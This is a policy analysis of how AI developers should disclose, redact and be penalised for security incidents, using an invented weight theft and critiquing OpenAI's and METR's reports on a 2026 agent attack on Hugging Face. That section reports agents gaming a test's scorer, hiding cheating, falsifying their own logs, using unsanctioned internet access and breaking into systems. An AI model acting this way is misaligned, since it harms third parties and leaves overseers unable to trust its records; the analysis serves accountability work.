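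Article 78 of the EU's AI Act binds the AI Office and everyone else who applies the Act to confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167* explains that the article protects trade secrets, public security and criminal proceedings, among other interests. The article lets officials issue warnings but doesn't say when outsiders can expect to read a report. An analysis published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article appears balanced but favours secrecy in practice. Arnold and Llerena point out that the article also allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. American officials might therefore learn about an incident at an American developer from the EU.

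The SEC's rule requires publication by default. The Attorney General can delay a filing for up to 30 days, then for another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances for 60 more. After that, only the SEC can extend the delay. A company still waiting for an answer to its delay request must file on time, according to Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023).

In a rare known case of a national security delay, AT&T still told the public within three months. In April 2024, it learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records, which turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the breach on 12 July, 84 days after it first heard of the claim.

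CIRCIA, the federal reporting law for critical infrastructure, offers companies the most protection. Reports filed under it are exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, according to FindLaw. Under the text published by GovInfo, a company does not lose legal privilege or trade secret protection by reporting, and nobody can sue it for having submitted a report. Nobody can use the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in a lawsuit, but victims who sue can still use the company's logs and ordinary emails to prove their case.

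These protections are not yet in use. CISA, the agency responsible, sent its final rule for White House review on 1 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

### Evidence on the effects of disclosure

The best-known study of breach disclosure laws, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. States adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in the identity thefts that consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 in states with and without a law.

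That result supports notifying affected people more directly than it supports publishing reports. A person who receives a notice can watch their bank account or freeze their credit, but someone who reads about a stolen model has fewer ways to respond. The laws may also have worked because companies improved their security to avoid sending notices, and a duty to publish could have the same effect on AI developers.

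Research on share prices suggests that companies left to themselves hide the worst incidents. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that American companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month when the attack came to light, share prices fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones. The withheld attacks were probably more serious, so secrecy did not necessarily cause the larger fall.

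Delay can also benefit people who know about an incident before the public does. The SEC cites evidence that late disclosure leads investors to misprice shares and that hackers and employees can profit by trading before the disclosure. Jun Ying, an executive at the credit agency Equifax, sold his shares before the company announced its 2017 breach and received a four-month prison sentence.

The SEC's rule has not always produced informative filings. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed them in 2024 and found that fewer than one in ten described a material impact. The companies may not have known the impact within four days, or may have filed as a precaution.

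Attackers have tried to use disclosure duties for extortion. In November 2023, the ransomware gang ALPHV reported its own victim, the lending-software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the break-in. The SEC's disclosure rule had not yet taken effect, so MeridianLink had not missed a deadline. Another gang, Ransomed, threatened victims that year with fines under European data protection law and demanded less than it claimed the fines would be. Disclosure duties do create this risk, but a gang can make the threat only while the victim is hiding the incident, so prompt reporting removes it.

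Five financial industry groups petitioned the SEC on 22 May 2025 to drop its incident rule. According to LexBlog, the groups argued that public filings conflict with confidential reporting, that the permitted delay is too narrow and complicated, and that the rule confuses the market. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) cites the petition. The first two arguments are stronger against early publication of technical detail than against a short statement that someone has stolen a model. Too few thefts of model weights are known for anyone to measure the effect of making such thefts public.

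### Aviation's confidential near-miss reports

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach instruction and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew did not know about the earlier incident.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove the identifying information, return the part of the form with the reporter's name and add many of the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it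 within 10 days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

The system has received more than two million reports, and pilots can learn from mistakes that nobody would otherwise have admitted. The tradeoff is that the public can't hold anyone responsible. Readers can't tell which airline had the problem, nobody can check the story with the reporter years later, and the number of reports can't be used to work out how often a mistake happens.

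Aviation's confidential reporting does not cover accidents, which public investigators examine, naming the airline. The same division would suit AI developers. A failed attempt to steal model weights could be reported confidentially, but a successful theft would be treated like a crash, with a public investigation that names the developer.

### Anonymous summaries with only a few developers

NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others. A state has far fewer places to hide an AI developer, especially since New York and Illinois will publish the names of the large ones. Suppose that there are eight names on the Illinois list, and that the theft from Northmere has led to an injury, so that Northmere must report it. Officials could include more or less of this in their yearly summary:

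| Information in the summary | Developers it could describe |
|---|---|
| One developer reported a critical safety incident | 8 |
| Someone had stolen the weights of a private model | 6, because two developers publish all their weights |
| The thief had used a contractor's key in March | 1, because only Northmere had notified customers of a break-in that month |

The last line is the most useful to other developers, but it also identifies Northmere. Officials could protect the company by publishing only the first line, but then other developers wouldn't learn to check their contractors' keys. Even a summary that gives only totals can reveal something, because a developer that reported one of two incidents knows that the other happened at a rival.

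Statistical agencies often withhold small numbers for this reason. The federal agency that runs Medicare does not publish patient counts from 1 to 10. An AI regulator that followed the same practice might publish no figures for years.

A summary can also be empty because the legal definition of an incident is narrow. California's first summary might contain no incidents, since none of the agent break-ins of 2026 clearly met the state's threshold, and a reader could easily conclude that nothing had gone wrong. Yearly summaries suit near misses and long-term trends, but a serious theft needs its own report naming the developer.

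### Three versions of one report

A developer can satisfy most legitimate claims to secrecy by writing three versions of its post-incident report. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) explains that the Act already divides information about models in a similar way, with sensitive material going to narrower audiences.

| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
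| Full | The regulator | Everything except lawyers' advice |
| Technical | Other developers, software makers and anyone else who must act | How the thief got in, how to recognise the same attack and what to do about it |
| Public | Everyone | The full version, with redactions |

The developer should send out each fact in the technical version as soon as it learns it, because another company may need to cancel a key that day. Recipients would have to keep each fact confidential until it became public.

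Hackers may target the regulator to get the full version of a report. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security information, although CISA found no evidence that they took any data. The full version should therefore describe an unfixed flaw without including working attack code, and the regulator should store it on a system with few users.

The public version should always include the fact of the theft, the model's name, whether the thief has a complete copy and what readers can do to protect themselves. Only a written decision by a senior official outside the developer should delay these facts, for 30 days at a time and 120 days in total. For everything else, each redaction should meet three conditions:

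- **A stated reason.** The developer marks where it has removed something, describes the type of information and gives the reason for that passage. A general list of reasons at the end is not enough.
- **An independent check.** Someone who has read the full version decides within 10 working days whether each reason is valid. The developer publishes on time without waiting for the decision, and restores any passage that fails the check.
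- **An expiry date.** The developer publishes the passage on that date unless the reviewer has approved an extension. Names of individuals and lawyers' advice need no date.

A regulator's staff could do the checking, or an outside auditor could do it under contract. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors and show them the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result.

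Some commenters on the SEC's rule proposed a sealed report that would become public when the police investigation ended. A fixed date for unsealing the report is safer, because an investigation can stay open for years.

### One paragraph for three readers

Northmere finishes its report on 8 April 2027, 30 days after noticing the theft. Halden is the contractor whose key the thief used, and Gatepost is a program that controls access to Northmere's files. Both names are invented. The regulator receives this paragraph:

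> On 7 March, between 02:10 and 04:23, an unknown person copied the complete, unencrypted weights of Northmere-5 to a rented server at 203.0.113.44. The thief used a 14-month-old key with no expiry date that belonged to Halden's engineer Ana Ruiz. A fault in Gatepost let the key open the weights through the backup account. On 4 March, an alert had shown someone using the key from an unfamiliar country, but our analyst Tom Reed closed it without checking.

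Gatepost's maker, its other customers and Halden's other clients receive the technical version:

> A fault in Gatepost lets a contractor's key open restricted files through the backup account. Disable that account until Gatepost's maker releases a repair. Cancel all Halden keys and any keys created with them. Search your logs from January 2026 onward for connections to 203.0.113.44 and for use of Halden keys from unfamiliar countries.

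Everyone else can read the public version:

> On 7 March, an unknown person copied the complete, unencrypted weights of Northmere-5 in about two hours. The thief used a key belonging to an engineer at our contractor Halden, which was 14 months old and had no expiry date. [Removed: a software fault. Reason: no repair exists. Expires: 10 June.] [Removed: the address of the server that received the weights. Reason: written police request. Expires: 8 May.] On 4 March, an alert had shown someone using the key from an unfamiliar country, but our analyst closed it without checking. [Removed throughout: two employees' names. Reason: personal data. No expiry.]

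The ignored alert stays in the public version because it would not help a thief, even though it embarrasses Northmere. Halden's name stays in too. Northmere might have withheld it in the first week, while Halden's other clients were cancelling their keys, but by April they have finished.

Northmere told Gatepost's maker about the fault on 12 March, so the 90 days end on 10 June. If there is no repair by then, Northmere publishes the sentence about Gatepost anyway, unless the reviewer has approved an extension. Publishing it could help a thief attack a company that has not disabled its backup account. But keeping the fault secret would leave Gatepost's customers exposed if they had never received the technical version.

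## Checking a published report and penalising a missing one

A post-incident report can omit the most important facts even if every sentence in it is accurate. Outsiders can't inspect a developer's systems, but they can check whether the report's dates and numbers agree, whether the stated cause explains the incident, and who besides the developer has seen the evidence. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a useful example because the victim, the developer and an outside investigator all published accounts.

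### Reading OpenAI's own report

A reader can start by looking for unexplained gaps in the timeline. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives enough dates to find its weakest point. Around 26 May, OpenAI writes, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Staff who investigated an alert on 27 June also found a message board. Yet when OpenAI shut down the affected service on 5 July, about 40 days after the internal team's discovery, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board. OpenAI left its handling of such warnings to a separate review, which it had not finished.

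Comparing two accounts can reveal gaps that neither shows alone. OpenAI writes that it preserved the service's storage on 5 July. It told METR, the non-profit that investigated the incident, that a switch to a fresh copy on 6 July had erased the agents' earlier messages. Both statements can be true if OpenAI saved the old storage before the switch. But METR saw only one agent's record from before the switch, so a reader should ask whether the earlier messages survive and whether anyone has read them.

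A root cause is something the developer could have changed to prevent the incident. For the theft from Northmere, the invented developer, "Nobody was responsible for making contractors' keys expire" gives a root cause, while "The thief used a stolen key" only describes the theft. OpenAI blames its agents' behaviour on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. This explains a good deal about the models, but not why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June. "Rare" is also hard to accept, because OpenAI's own timeline has agents leaving each other messages in May and June.

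Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company gave the agents. METR partly filled this gap by summarising the instructions, which told agents to solve each task in one specified way. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems.

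Readers should also check who wrote a report and who hired the experts. OpenAI wrote this one and engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate "key findings". OpenAI says it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, so it might claim privilege over the firm's work. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a reader should look for a list of what the expert checked and find out whether the expert was free to publish.

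Corrections are not a bad sign if they are dated. Dubach makes this point about OpenAI's changes to its first account in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, saying that the failure would have been to change the account silently.

### The terms of METR's investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. It is 91 pages long and sets out the terms in detail.

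| Subject | What METR and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Time | Six days in OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
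| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| No access to | The main model involved, or OpenAI's systems directly |
| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |

The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice. Ajeya Cotra of METR said they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves.

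OpenAI's control over publication was the most serious limit. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. To protect readers, METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. An outside investigator should insist on such a statement before starting work, because it can refuse to sign one that is untrue.

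METR took no fee, but it depends on developers being willing to give it access. It acknowledges knowing that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator appointed by a regulator would not need companies to invite it back.

The agreed questions left out much of what a regulator would want to know, including how OpenAI had investigated the incident, whether its safeguards worked and what it planned to fix. A week after OpenAI's first disclosure, METR had called on developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own investigation did not fully meet that standard, because it did not cover how the behaviour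 arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the investigation covered a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the argument from trade secrets, saying that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property.

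### Testing whether the evidence is complete

"We found no evidence" means little unless the reader knows which records the investigators searched, which dates the records covered, and how much was missing. METR found a way to measure this.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected. METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find each one being written. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple text search that METR could check. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, a slip that doesn't affect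 the result.)

If METR had stopped after its first visit, it would have based its findings on less than a third of the activity without knowing it. A regulator could ask for the same test after other incidents. Northmere's investigators, for example, could randomly pick 100 outbound transfers from its network in the weeks before the theft and report how many they could explain.

Even in the larger set, many transcripts were missing some activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so METR had to estimate when they happened. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of their own records. METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique, but could not rule out that an agent had successfully erased something. A report should state whether the culprit could have altered the logs, as with DigiNotar's intruder.

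The investigators had too much material to read, so they analysed it with AI agents running on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. AI analysis will probably be unavoidable in incidents of this size. A report that relies on it should include the model's name and how much of the analysis a person checked, as METR's does.

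### What METR confirmed, corrected and could not check

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Models involved | Confirmed: about 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| End of the attack | Confirmed: 13 July |
| Scale | Added: about 700 agents took part |
| Motive | Corrected: the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored |
| Concealment | Confirmed: agents tried to hide their cheating from the scoring system |
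| First serious compromise, on 26 June | Not checked |
| Break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July | Not covered |
| OpenAI's technical report | Not checked; METR had not seen it before publication |

The correction about motive is the most important. OpenAI's report of the same day still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face to find out how to fool the scoring system so that it would not disqualify them for cheating. METR's version is more convincing because METR traced the plan through the agents' messages and reasoning. A developer that believed OpenAI's version might only hide the answers better, which would not have removed this motive.

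The number of agents also surprised people. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) contrasted METR's figure of roughly 700 with an earlier belief that there had been one or two. OpenAI had named two models, and each can run as hundreds of agents at once, so its first account was not necessarily false. But a report should state both how many models and how many agents were involved.

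METR did not check OpenAI's report, so the investigation does not prove that the report is correct. The best independent support for OpenAI's account comes from the victim, Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. Each company had therefore discovered the same theft separately.

### Finding incidents that nobody reported

An authority can't penalise a developer for failing to report an incident if it never learns of the incident. California will have to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether developers are complying, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. There are other ways to find out, but each misses some incidents.

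| Method | What it finds best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs | Incidents that nobody noticed at the time | Someone still has to search them |
| Audits | Alerts that never led to a report | The auditor may see only what the contract covers |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Employees may not know, or may fear for their jobs |
| Matching victims' reports with developers' | Break-ins by agents, misuse of stolen credentials | Many victims notice nothing |
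| Officials inside the company | Warnings as they arrive | Officials can become too close to the company |

Logs come first because the other methods depend on them. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's code of practice requires developers to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. A developer won't have documented an incident it never recognised, so a rule needs to require developers to keep the raw logs as well.

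JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 and that developers must publish the results. According to Wilson Sonsini, the audits check compliance with the law's safety framework requirements, so an auditor may have no reason to look for unreported incidents unless the framework contains a promise about them. A better audit would follow a random sample of security alerts to their conclusion. At OpenAI, such a sample might have included the alert of 27 June.

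Whistleblowers are most useful when executives know about an incident and hide it. California protects employees who report violations, but legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to the California State Assembly. This exclusion suits the industry poorly because outside firms run many of the tests, and the person best placed to report Northmere's theft might work for its contractor.

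An authority can easily match reports by comparing the times, addresses and account names that a victim recorded with what developers have filed. Everyone should use the same time zone, since even the date of a breach can differ between Canberra and San Francisco. In the 2026 cases, though, Hugging Face was the only victim known to have noticed an agent without being told. Matching is even less useful for stolen weights, because the thief may not use the model against anyone for months.

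Officials working inside the company could see an alert on the day it arrives. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators in AI companies. The US nuclear regulator already keeps resident inspectors at power plants and moves them after a few years to keep them independent. However, on-site officials can still fail to act in time, as bank examiners inside JPMorgan Chase did in 2012 on trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion.

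For most developers, surprise audits and logs kept for a long time would probably achieve more for the money than officials permanently stationed on site. Stationing officials makes more sense at the few companies whose models would be most dangerous if stolen.

### What silence can cost

| Law | Maximum fine for failing to report | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
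| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| SEC incident rule | Set by a court or settlement | SEC |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | No fine; a subpoena, then possible contempt of court | CISA, through the US Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
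| EU data protection regulation | 2% of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | National data protection authorities |
| EU cybersecurity directive | At least 2% of turnover or €10 million for essential services | National authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 2.5% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | National authorities |
| UK data protection law | 2% of turnover or £8.7 million, whichever is higher | Information Commissioner |
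| Australia's Privacy Act | A$50 million or more for a serious breach | Information commissioner, through a court |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases | Government authorities |

The American state fines are tiny for the companies they target. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the $3 million maximum equals about 23 minutes of its revenue. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) give the wording of two of the three laws. Neither section makes each day of delay a separate violation, so a developer could argue that a report a year late counts as a single violation.

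Lawmakers had considered larger penalties. California reduced its maximum from $10 million, and New York lowered its maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Even $30 million would have been less than four hours of Anthropic's income.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of a developer's turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. Using the previous year's turnover lowers the maximum for a company growing this fast, however. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and a full year at that rate would put the maximum at about $170 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could do the developer more harm than a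 fine.

Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. In 2025, an Australian court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach, of which A$800,000 was for notifying the commissioner too slowly. In 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay the SEC between $990,000 and $4 million each over misleading reports that played down how a hack had affected them.

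Victims and the public cannot sue for these state penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's law does not, but only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. California does let employees sue if a developer punishes them for reporting, and they may recover lawyers' fees. A victim's best option is to send evidence to the attorney general, who may decide not to act.

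### Punishing silence without discouraging searches

With better detection, a moderate fine can work where even a large one would have failed. Suppose Northmere has revenue of $2 billion a year and expects to save $20 million by hiding the theft. If the authorities discover one hidden incident in ten, a $1 million fine costs Northmere $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make hiding the theft unprofitable on average, but 3% of Northmere's revenue is only $60 million. If better logs and audits let the authorities discover half of all hidden incidents, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough.

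But very heavy fines would give developers even more reason not to look for thefts, and their lawyers might discourage staff from writing down suspicions. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. That could work for near misses, but when a developer's weights are stolen, it has to be named and held accountable.

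The largest penalties should apply to concealing an incident, filing a false report or destroying logs, rather than to having an incident. The penalty for failing to keep the required logs should be close to the one for concealment. Otherwise a developer could save money by destroying evidence of a reportable incident. The fine for a late report should grow with each day of delay, so that a company that has missed the deadline still has a reason to report.

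A developer that reports on time should not be fined for errors in its first report if it made an honest effort and corrected them. China's reporting rules go further, letting the authorities reduce or waive liability for a company that took reasonable precautions, reported as required and worked to limit the damage. The rules also set heavier penalties for late or hidden reports that lead to serious harm.

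If protection for prompt reporters also covers the conduct that caused the incident, developers escape responsibility for that conduct. Northmere left a contractor's key active for 14 months and closed an alert without checking it. Reporting the theft within 72 hours should spare it a fine for failing to report, and perhaps reduce its other fines. Customers should still be able to sue, and a regulator should still be able to order repairs. Northmere should not receive the same leniency if it reports a second theft that used another key that never expired.

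Some developers will report an incident only if they expect someone else to report it first. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. An AI regulator could likewise reduce the penalty only for a developer that reports before the regulator hears from a victim, contractor or employee. Northmere's contractor knows about the key, so Northmere might not be first if it waited.
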